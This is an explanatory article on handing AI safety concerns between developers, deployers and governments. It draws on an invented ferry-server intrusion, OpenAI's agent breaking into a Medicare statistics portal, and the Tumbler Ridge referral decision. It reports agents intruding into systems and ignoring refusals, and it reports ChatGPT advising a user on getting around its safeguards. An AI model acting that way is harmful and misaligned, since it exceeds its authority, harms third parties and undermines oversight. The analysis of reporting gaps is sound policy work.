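# Handoffs of AI safety responsibility without an agreed procedure

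## What changes hands when safety responsibility is passed on?

In AI safety, a handoff occurs when one body (the sender) passes a safety concern, or the duty to act on it, to another body (the receiver) that should take it up. Either may be an AI developer, a company that runs a developer's model inside its own product, a police force or a regulator, and the two are often in different countries. Hospitals and air traffic control centres routinely make handoffs under written procedures. Few such procedures exist for AI systems, so people tend to work out who must be told of a problem, and who acts on it, while the problem is still going on.

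In an invented case, a Canadian developer uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) to compare freight prices on the open internet. Three weeks later, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the agent got into the booking server of a ferry operator in Chile, copied some files and left a small program behind. The agent ran on rented machines in Ireland, and a testing firm in Britain had set the task. Nobody in Chile has noticed. The engineer tells her head of security, who emails the ferry operator that evening.

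### Four things that can pass

The email contains information about what the agent did, when, and what it may have left on the server. Sending it notifies the receiver but does not by itself transfer any duty. Medicine makes the same distinction. *Teaching clinical handover with ISBAR*, a paper on training hospital staff, uses a definition of handover as an exchange of information "accompanying either a transfer of control over, or of responsibility for, the patient". By that definition, the email is only the information that accompanies a handover. The word "either" also allows control and responsibility to be transferred separately.

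The task of responding has to be split, because only the ferry operator can take the booking server offline, remove the program and check the bookings, and only the developer can stop the agent and search the other logs for other victims. Each side can easily assume that the other has the larger share. Clinicians also recognize partial handoffs, and *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* defines the transfer as covering "some or all aspects of care", temporarily or permanently.

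Control is the practical ability to change or stop a system. The developer controls the agent, the Irish host controls the machines, and the ferry operator controls its server. The email doesn't change this. A Chilean regulator could learn every detail and still be unable to stop the agent. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) distinguishes the technical capacity to stop a system from the legal authority to order a stop. He notes that AI laws in the US states impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't grant the power to interrupt a running system. He also had two language models code some 1,200 incidents of AI harm. In roughly four out of five, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These proportions are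 rough because language models did the coding.

Air traffic control deliberately separates information from control. Under ICAO's *Air Traffic Management* (2016), the procedures of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, a pilot's radio contact normally moves to the next centre five minutes before the aircraft is due to reach the boundary, while responsibility for control moves at the boundary itself or at another agreed point. In between, the new centre talks to the aircraft but may not change its clearance without the old centre's approval. Neighbouring centres set both points in a letter of agreement on how they pass aircraft to each other. The letter also covers areas of responsibility, means of communication and what to do when something goes wrong.

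Legal liability determines who answers in law for the harm and who pays. Legislation and courts allocate it, so the developer cannot transfer it to Chile by email. A contract can at most shift the cost between the parties who signed it. A body can also hand over a whole task and still keep the legal duty. For example, *Lines in the Sky Seamless Cross Border ATS* (2024), published by the air navigation industry's association, CANSO, explains that a state may let others run air navigation services but must still designate, regulate and supervise those providers.

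A legal duty can also pass to a company that has received no message and does not know it has the duty. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the obligations of the system's provider. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a closed-door session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, adds that such companies often lack the technical capacity to judge whether their changes have this effect.

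### The stages of a handoff

A complete handoff begins with detection, when somebody notices the problem. The sender then decides to tell someone, chooses a receiver, and notifies it. Acknowledgement is the receiver's confirmation that the message has arrived and that someone able to judge it has read it. Acceptance is the receiver's explicit statement that it now has the duty to act. Action follows, and at the end comes closure, the recorded decision that the concern is over, together with the evidence for that decision. A missing stage looks quite different from the two ends:

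| Missing stage | What the sender sees | What the receiver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs that nobody has read | Nothing, or odd traffic with no known source |
| Decision to tell | An internal debate with no end date | Nothing, and so nothing to ask about |
| Choice of receiver | A finding and no address | A message that belongs to some other office |
| Notification | A draft that still lacks a signature | The same silence as if nothing had happened |
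| Acknowledgement | A sent email, perhaps with an automatic reply | An unopened item in a queue |
| Acceptance | A polite answer that promises nothing | An interesting report about someone else's problem |
| Action | A promise, and no change in the system | A task on somebody's list |
| Closure | A file that stays open for no clear reason | A repaired server that nobody dares to switch on |

In the ferry case, the engineer escalates her concern when she tells her head of security. Escalation means taking a concern to a more senior level or to a wider set of bodies, and it can happen at any stage, on either side. It does not replace a handoff, because the concern may reach the developer's board while the ferry operator still knows nothing about it.

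Choosing the receiver is the stage where other fields help least, because their procedures mostly treat the choice as settled. The four-part dialogue that ICAO prescribes (notification, coordination of the conditions, acceptance, transfer of control) can start at notification because the aircraft's route already determines which centre comes next. If an aircraft's position is in doubt, ICAO's default is that the centre in whose region it last made radio contact normally coordinates the alert. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), a warning to US hospitals from the body that accredits them, explicitly assumes that the correct receiver is already involved. An AI developer cannot assume this, since the ferry operator has the strongest claim to hear about the intrusion, but Chile's cybersecurity authorities, a regulator in Canada and the host in Ireland all have some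 claim, and geography does not determine how to rank them.

A point of contact removes part of the difficulty. It is a named office or person, reachable at stated hours, that receives notifications for a body or a country. Sea and air rescue systems include them by design. The Hong Kong Marine Department defines a search and rescue point of contact as one designated by the national administration to receive distress alerts and pass the information to the appropriate authorities. The office does not need lifeboats of its own. Once a foreign sender has found it, people who know the country can decide who should act.

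Acknowledgement and acceptance are easy to confuse, especially for a sender who would like to be finished. The Joint Commission separates them by having the sender transmit the data and release care of the patient, and the receiver take in the data and accept that care. AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*, a US government site's summary of the same alert, likewise defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance" of responsibility. If the sender releases care and the receiver never accepts it, nobody is responsible for the patient. By this medical standard, the email to Chile is not yet a handoff. The broader meaning, in which passing on the concern already counts, fits how people actually pass on AI concerns, but it lets a developer claim to have handed over a problem when nobody accepted it.

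Even a reply may not show that the recipient understood the message. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*, a paper on the accuracy of clinical handovers, argues that handovers need two-way communication through which both sides construct an agreed understanding of the patient. The ferry operator's technicians might answer "received, we are dealing with it" and mean the copied files, having missed the sentence about the program.

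Air traffic controllers can rely on silence in some transfers. Once two centres have agreed the conditions of a transfer, the accepting centre normally does not need to confirm that it has taken control. It has to tell the other centre only if the aircraft fails to make contact as expected. This works because both centres know beforehand what silence means. Between two companies that have never dealt with each other, silence might mean that the receiver has fixed the server or that the email went to spam.

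Closing an incident gets the least attention. For a missing aircraft, ICAO requires the centre in charge of the alert to announce when the emergency is over. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists what a body may do once it has an incident report: share the information with others, disclose it to the public, conduct an audit or take regulatory action. These steps are useful, but none by itself lets the Canadian developer know whether the program is gone from the server.

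### What "no formal protocol" covers

People who complain that no protocol exists may mean quite different things. Sometimes there is no rule at all. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, identifies two US federal bodies that could collect reports of AI incidents, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but notes that neither has a mandate to require developers to submit them.

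In other cases a rule exists but applies only within one jurisdiction. Wei and Heim describe the EU AI Act as requiring providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. A duty like this ends when the regulator receives the report. It does not cover whether the regulator then tells a counterpart abroad or the foreign company that the system affected. The experts at The Future Society's session worried that incidents would be missed because of this kind of gap between jurisdictions.

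A rule may also exist but cover a different kind of event. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), India includes AI-assisted exploitation in an existing duty to report incidents within six hours under its computer emergency response regime. That duty suits an intrusion like the one in Chile, but it is of little use when a chatbot has coached a user towards violence and no computer has been compromised.

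The most common borrowed practice is probably coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw privately tells the system's owner before publishing it. It is designed for a finder who has looked at the system without damaging it. In the ferry case, the finder's own system was the intruder, so the message has to report the intrusion as well as the flaw. The recipient's staff may well file it with ordinary tips. OpenAI sent its notice that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

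Finally, a good rule may exist without staff knowing it. The Future Society's experts described staff who were never trained in response procedures, or were trained so long ago that they have forgotten them, and procedures that advances in AI have made obsolete. These are experts' impressions from a single session, with no count of organisations, though the problem is common in large organisations and it would be odd if AI companies were exempt. It also needs a different remedy, because writing another rule doesn't help people who haven't read the current one.

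Whether a rule applies often depends on what counts as an "incident". Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Wei and Heim use a similar definition and found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The Future Society's annex compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms and near-harms. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires a grave result, such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers single episodes of severe harm and includes cases where a model evades its developer's control. The ferry intrusion would clearly qualify for the database. It would probably not count as serious under the EU definition as long as the boats kept running and no fundamental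 right was at stake. In California, the dispute would be over whether the agent had evaded control or merely had too much freedom.

### Why AI systems produce such cases

One AI system serves many countries at once, and its developer often cannot treat them separately. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a US developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Harm also spreads across countries. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things that users had not intended. To receive these warnings, each organisation needed a contact address and someone to read the message.

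The bodies involved are also seldom the same. The Future Society gives the example of an incident in one country that involves a model from a second and infrastructure in a third. Developers know how a model behaves, the companies that deploy it see effects that developers never see, and confidentiality clauses typically keep each from looking at the other's data. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten real and structured incidents. It found cases in which the developer sees the triggering event, such as a model's help with a weapon, but doesn't see any harm that follows. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore asks for clear handoffs and escalation paths between model developers, platform providers and the companies that deploy the models.

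Pesticides also pass through many hands and harm people far from the manufacturer, and Wei and Heim describe the extensive reporting system that has grown up around them, from farm workers and poison control centres to US federal agencies and the World Health Organization. But a poisoned farm worker usually knows that something is wrong and can go to a doctor, while the ferry operator does not know. According to the survey of middle-power jurisdictions, Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, meaning that the developer both sees the problem and decides whether to escalate it. Every step after detection then depends on a decision inside one company in another country, and the affected organisation has no way to ask about it.

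## How did news of the Medicare breach reach the Australian government?

An incident similar to the invented ferry operator's story happened in June 2026 to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data along with the public figures. Researchers use the portal for aggregate numbers, and it holds no patient records.

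The handoff that followed is unusually well documented. On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from them. Dates and times here follow that timeline and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time unless marked otherwise.

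### From the breach to the email

The agent got into the portal between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June. Several press reports give 18 June instead, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published two months before the documents, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Both dates can be right, because 4am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team works. The time difference may also explain why TechRadar dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and the tabled record dates it to 12 August. TechRadar's figure of 84 days between breach and notice seems to run from the Californian date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. On either calendar alone, the gap is 83 days.

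Nobody was watching the agent closely enough to catch the incident in June. OpenAI's security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", while the company was looking for further misbehaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened.

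Both sides share responsibility for those 54 days, because Services Australia hadn't noticed an intruder in its own portal either. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. His answer suits OpenAI, but the tabled timeline doesn't contradict it.

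OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. Its staff had the incident on file by 12 August, but they didn't send the email until 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together on AI models. It is unclear whether news of the breach had reached Altman by then, about three weeks after OpenAI's staff recorded it.

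The flaw was still in the portal when Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September, so for at least 34 days after OpenAI had a record of it, anyone else who found it could have tried to use it. This risk was fairly small because the flaw gave access to aggregate statistics. In a hospital's booking system, the same risk might have been the main harm from the delay.

### From the email to the Prime Minister

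OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips. The team described the flaw and what the model had done, and said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. It offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence.

Cybersecurity staff found the message about 35 and a half hours later, at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, and began to triage it. A daily sweep should find a message within about a day, so Thursday's sweep either missed the email, took place before 2.42am, or didn't happen. Services Australia also has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI had emailed the inbox.

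After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, staff began "initial validation", and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, warned other technology executives of "a potential vulnerability". Analysts in the operation centre worked on it overnight. On Tuesday the agency's penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, helped confirm that the flaw was real. The agency escalated the incident, marked its impact as "low", and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that handles cyber threats, at 5.26pm. The portal went offline at 6pm.

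On Wednesday the signals directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team. Information Age's timeline records no earlier response to the company's email, sent six days before. Someone may have sent a short reply that nobody thought worth tabling. If not, OpenAI waited six days for any acknowledgement that a person had read its message. On 17 September the directorate helped to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, twelve days after the company had first offered a briefing, though Services Australia held several discussions with OpenAI in between.

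Executives decided on Wednesday 16 September that McDonald would brief Gallagher's office on the breach the next day, during a "regular catchup". After learning of it, Gallagher asked for an "urgent formal meeting", which she held on Friday 18 September. On Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email, her team informed the offices of Albanese, Marles and four other ministers. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the breach that day.

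Albanese made the breach public from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) shortly after 7am on Thursday 24 September in Australia, when it was still Wednesday in New York.

| Interval | Length | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days | Both, since neither noticed |
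| Internal record to email (10 September, 2.42am) | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading (11 September, 2.12pm) | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to signals directorate (15 September, 5.26pm) | Just over 4 days | Services Australia |
| Signals directorate to Prime Minister's office (19 September) | 4 days | Services Australia and the minister's office |
| Prime Minister's office to the public (24 September) | 5 days | Ministers |

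Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI then held the news for 29 days before writing to anyone in Australia, and Australian officials took nine more days to pass it to the Prime Minister's office. Of the 92 days in total, 83 passed before OpenAI wrote, which favours the government's version of events. Leaving out the 54 days when neither side knew favours it less, because the government then accounts for nine of the remaining 38 days.

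### What the "low" mark left out

Services Australia handled the email respectably by the standards for an ordinary vulnerability report. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied agencies published guidance advising organisations to acknowledge such reports, ideally within two or three business days, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Services Australia's staff opened the email on the second business day. CISA's own record was worse. Days before the guidance came out, CISA admitted that a researcher had struggled to alert it to its exposed access keys after nine notification emails went unanswered.

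Services Australia staff understandably took the message for an ordinary report, because OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and used the channel for such reports, and the portal was an old system that held statistics. They responded as such a report requires, checking that the weakness existed and working to repair it.

The "low" rating was probably right as a measure of damage to data. Marles and Albanese still described the effects as minor after the signals directorate had joined the investigation. But such a rating covers only the harm to one system. It does not reflect that the intruder was an AI agent doing things its developer had not intended, or that the break-in was twelve weeks old when the email arrived. The same agent had also tried and failed, earlier that morning, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

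Those facts change who needs to be told. The people who run a server can deal with a flaw in it more or less alone, but if an agent ignores refusals, somebody has to ask its developer where else it went and then warn those places. Services Australia could not have learned where else the agent went from its own logs. On 24 September Albanese named three other government websites that the agent might have interacted with, and Marles said those interactions appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

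The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in early 2026 to test and analyse new models, was an obvious body to ask such questions. At 4.24pm on Saturday 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved it. He answered that it hadn't, because "the initial effort has been on verification, mitigation and hunt", and offered to contact the institute the following week. The staffer suggested getting advice to the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". They discussed when to notify the institute, but not what it might contribute. The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald herself soon afterwards.

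Officials repeated the first classification in a ministerial submission of Friday 18 September, a briefing document "for noting". They described the breach as "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Less than a week later, a government taskforce was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The submission also relies heavily on OpenAI's account. Officials wrote that nothing so far pointed to anyone having read, changed or erased "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data", or to the intruder still having access. OpenAI's security team had used nearly the same list, in nearly the same order, in its email eight days before. On the day of the submission, Services Australia's analysts were still going through the logs to check that the model had done only what OpenAI described. The minister therefore received the developer's account of its own agent's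 behaviour before her agency had finished checking it. The officials' version is slightly more reassuring than OpenAI's, because they added "data" to the list of things with no evidence of access, although OpenAI had told them that the model had read internal files. They may have meant only data about people.

This doesn't prove that the "low" rating caused the delay. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting on the day her office heard, despite the rating, and two of the nine days were a weekend. McDonald's explanation is also reasonable, because a security team that briefs much of the government about an unconfirmed flaw will sometimes have to retract the warning. The rating does explain fairly well why the news travelled as it did. It reached the minister's office through a regular catch-up, and reached the bodies responsible for AI safety and national cyber coordination only after politicians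 had become involved.

On Friday morning an employee of Gallagher's office noticed that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents overseas and was promising to publish others on a fixed timetable, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. McDonald said he would seek the company's agreement to make nothing public "without mutual agreement". Officials had good reasons to want time to finish their checks, but such an agreement would have given the government a say in how long other organisations waited to hear about the breach.

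### The two sides' explanations

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI first explained the 29 days by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave a fuller explanation to parliament's joint select committee on AI on 6 October 2026. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the affected parties, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also said OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". The company had published an apology to Australians a week earlier.

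The original policy has some merit. A developer that searches billions of runs will find many episodes that look like intrusions but aren't, and each false alarm takes the receiver a few days of work, similar to what Services Australia did. OpenAI said around the time of the hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its search, using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data.

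OpenAI had the agent's logs, but only Services Australia had the server's. The agency's staff started work on the Monday and confirmed the flaw by the next day. OpenAI had investigated for 29 days without the people who could have settled part of the question in two. It did not use that time to prepare a careful approach to the agency, either. It sent a short email to a public inbox and had used AI to help write it, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

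Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected an agent misbehaving. He said Anthropic had looked for such cases on Australian government systems and found none, so it has not yet had to act on that commitment there.

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government, and that it was also unacceptable for the company to have only emailed a public mailbox. He raised the matter with Altman directly. Kwon accepted the criticism about the mailbox as well, telling the committee that OpenAI should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of government would know.

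OpenAI could have telephoned the signals directorate or asked its own Australian team to find a senior official. Either would have been better than using a public inbox, although somebody did eventually read the message there. It is harder to say which channel would have been right. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* required the government's review of the incident to consider the "obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems" for reporting such events, which suggests that the government had no settled pathway for this kind of message.

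ANAO, the national audit office, had already examined how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents in an audit published in 2024, and the agency agreed to 10 recommendations. The audit cites a finding that 82% of the government bodies in its comparison assessed themselves as having an incident response plan. But such a plan can still lack instructions for what to do when a foreign company writes to say that its software broke in three months ago.

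### What Australia has proposed since

The government announced a "rapid review" on the day it disclosed the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it, with bodies including the signals directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which was therefore helping to review its own response. That is normal for a quick internal exercise but a reason for some caution about the result. Before the review ended, the Department of Home Affairs told all federal departments and agencies to check their systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit. They have until the end of 2026 to check the most important systems and until the end of March 2027 for the rest, according to Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, a Romanian report relaying Australia's ABC News.

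On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from the review and said the government accepted all of them. The government withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't compare the recommendations with the findings or see what the reviewers concluded about the nine days.

Press coverage that day made the recommendations sound firmer than they were. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* opens by stating that Australia will make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue. In recommendation 3, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the reviewers only ask the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the accepted recommendations create no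 new duty and set no start date. In recommendation 4, the reviewers ask for ways to encourage early reporting, including of near misses. One model is Australia's existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.

Ministers made the stronger commitments. They plan a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, refuse independent checks of their models or breach mandatory safety obligations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. These plans depend on legislation the government intends to introduce to parliament in 2027, and as of late November 2026 no AI-specific reporting duty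 was in force. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October inquiry that they would welcome such a duty. They also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech public television report based on Reuters.

A reporting deadline for developers would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. A limit of a few days, counted from when OpenAI became aware of the breach, would have removed most of the 29 days before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. A company also has little reason to search its old logs if it can be punished for reporting a breach late but not for discovering it late. Protecting those who report what they find might encourage companies to search.

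The November package also includes measures relevant to the delays inside the government. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way of notifying the government, which is relevant to the 35-hour delay in the inbox. Officials are also to clarify when agencies must report and escalate incidents, after Services Australia took four days to tell the signals directorate. These details come from Head Topics, a site that republishes news. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* covers the standards, and *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* covers the agencies' reporting duties. Neither article gives the length of the reporting period for companies, which the government had not yet set.

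The reviewers also asked officials to consider new criminal law, including an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" harmful conduct by its model. Ministers don't expect such a law to affect OpenAI's position over Medicare. In September they had said the taskforce would consider whether to refer the breach to the police. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

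## When should a developer warn police in another country about a user?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI warned the Australian government late. In an earlier case in Canada, its staff saw signs that a user might be dangerous, considered telling the police, and decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police only months later, after eight people had died.

### The referral that OpenAI did not make

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

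OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered referring the account to police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold for a referral required.

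It is less clear what the staff said to each other. Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that worried employees had discussed telling the police. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, a post for a Canadian internet law clinic, writes that some of them urged the company to do so. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI ignored its reviewers' advice to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. No court has ruled on this allegation. If the reviewers disagreed among themselves, the threshold was hard to apply, but if managers overruled their recommendation to refer the case, a better-worded threshold might not have helped.

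What is known about the content of the conversations also comes from press reports. The US magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the user how to get around its safeguards. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article does not describe its sources. A second article followed in November, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) dates the conversations in it to the months before the attack. Some of them may therefore have taken place after the ban, in which case the reviewers of June 2025 would not have seen them. If the reports are accurate, a developer that refers such a conversation to the police also shows them how its own product behaved, which gives it a reason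 to hesitate.

OpenAI's first steps after the attack were slow. On 11 February, its representatives attended a meeting it had already arranged with British Columbia's government, but didn't mention the attacker's account. They may not yet have known that the attacker was a user the company had banned. The next day, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, according to TVN24, which cites the Canadian Press news agency. This suggests that OpenAI still had no working contact with the RCMP about eight months after it had considered a referral, and that if its reviewers had decided in June to warn the police, they would first have had to find out whom to call.

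### What OpenAI promised

O'Leary wrote her letter two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI. She said the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

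The older policy, as CP24 quotes it, said that OpenAI "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, drops the "may" and says that the company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be imminent, but reviewers can now infer imminence from less evidence, and outsiders cannot see how much less.

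The date of the change is also unclear. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened them before the attack without reopening the June case. When a developer lowers its threshold for referral, some accounts it has already banned would qualify. The developer could find those accounts in its own records, but O'Leary did not promise that OpenAI would look for them.

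She did promise the direct points of contact with Canadian police that the ministers had asked for. In late May, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had yet to provide its plan for these contacts. British Columbia's lawsuit, filed in September, claims that the company has not engaged meaningfully with Canada on safety since the attack. OpenAI may have made arrangements with the police that it hasn't published.

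O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of people who return after a ban. Its existing system had missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after the RCMP had announced her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then passed the account to the police. O'Leary also promised that the company would periodically check the thresholds in its automated monitoring and that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to local helplines.

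In October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown by place or outcome (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It also gave no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

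### What Canada has proposed

No Canadian law required OpenAI to warn the police in June 2025, and none did as of late November 2026. The federal government began with talks. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in late February, and Giansante writes that they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which ones the police should see. That would have moved part of the decision to Canada. O'Leary made a smaller offer in her letter, which was to work with the government and experts on OpenAI's own criteria.

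In June the government introduced an online safety bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a regulated chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill's chatbot provisions would not require operators to tell the police. Operators would have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and report how many notifications they made, to which forces and in what circumstances. An operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

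Cabinet could add measures for such situations by regulation, and might be able to require police notification that way. Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material under a separate law, so a duty to report would have a precedent.

British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Sharma, then the province's attorney general, later asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), agrees that the Code needs no change and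 expects the bill's new duties to make such cases easier to argue in court. This dispute is mostly about who is responsible after harm occurs. A stronger threat of punishment might make a company refer more accounts, but it wouldn't help a reviewer decide which ones to refer.

By late November the bill was before the Commons heritage committee. Western Standard's *MPs hear digital safety bill could push social media companies to censor* describes evidence given there, mainly about lawful posts on social media.

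### How many warnings would be mistaken?

Giansante argues that companies should not set their own thresholds. She writes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. Both comparisons have limits. Canadian banks report to a specialised agency, FINTRAC, which screens the reports before any police force sees them. A doctor has usually met the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers have only text and account data. People also write violent text for many harmless reasons, including fiction.

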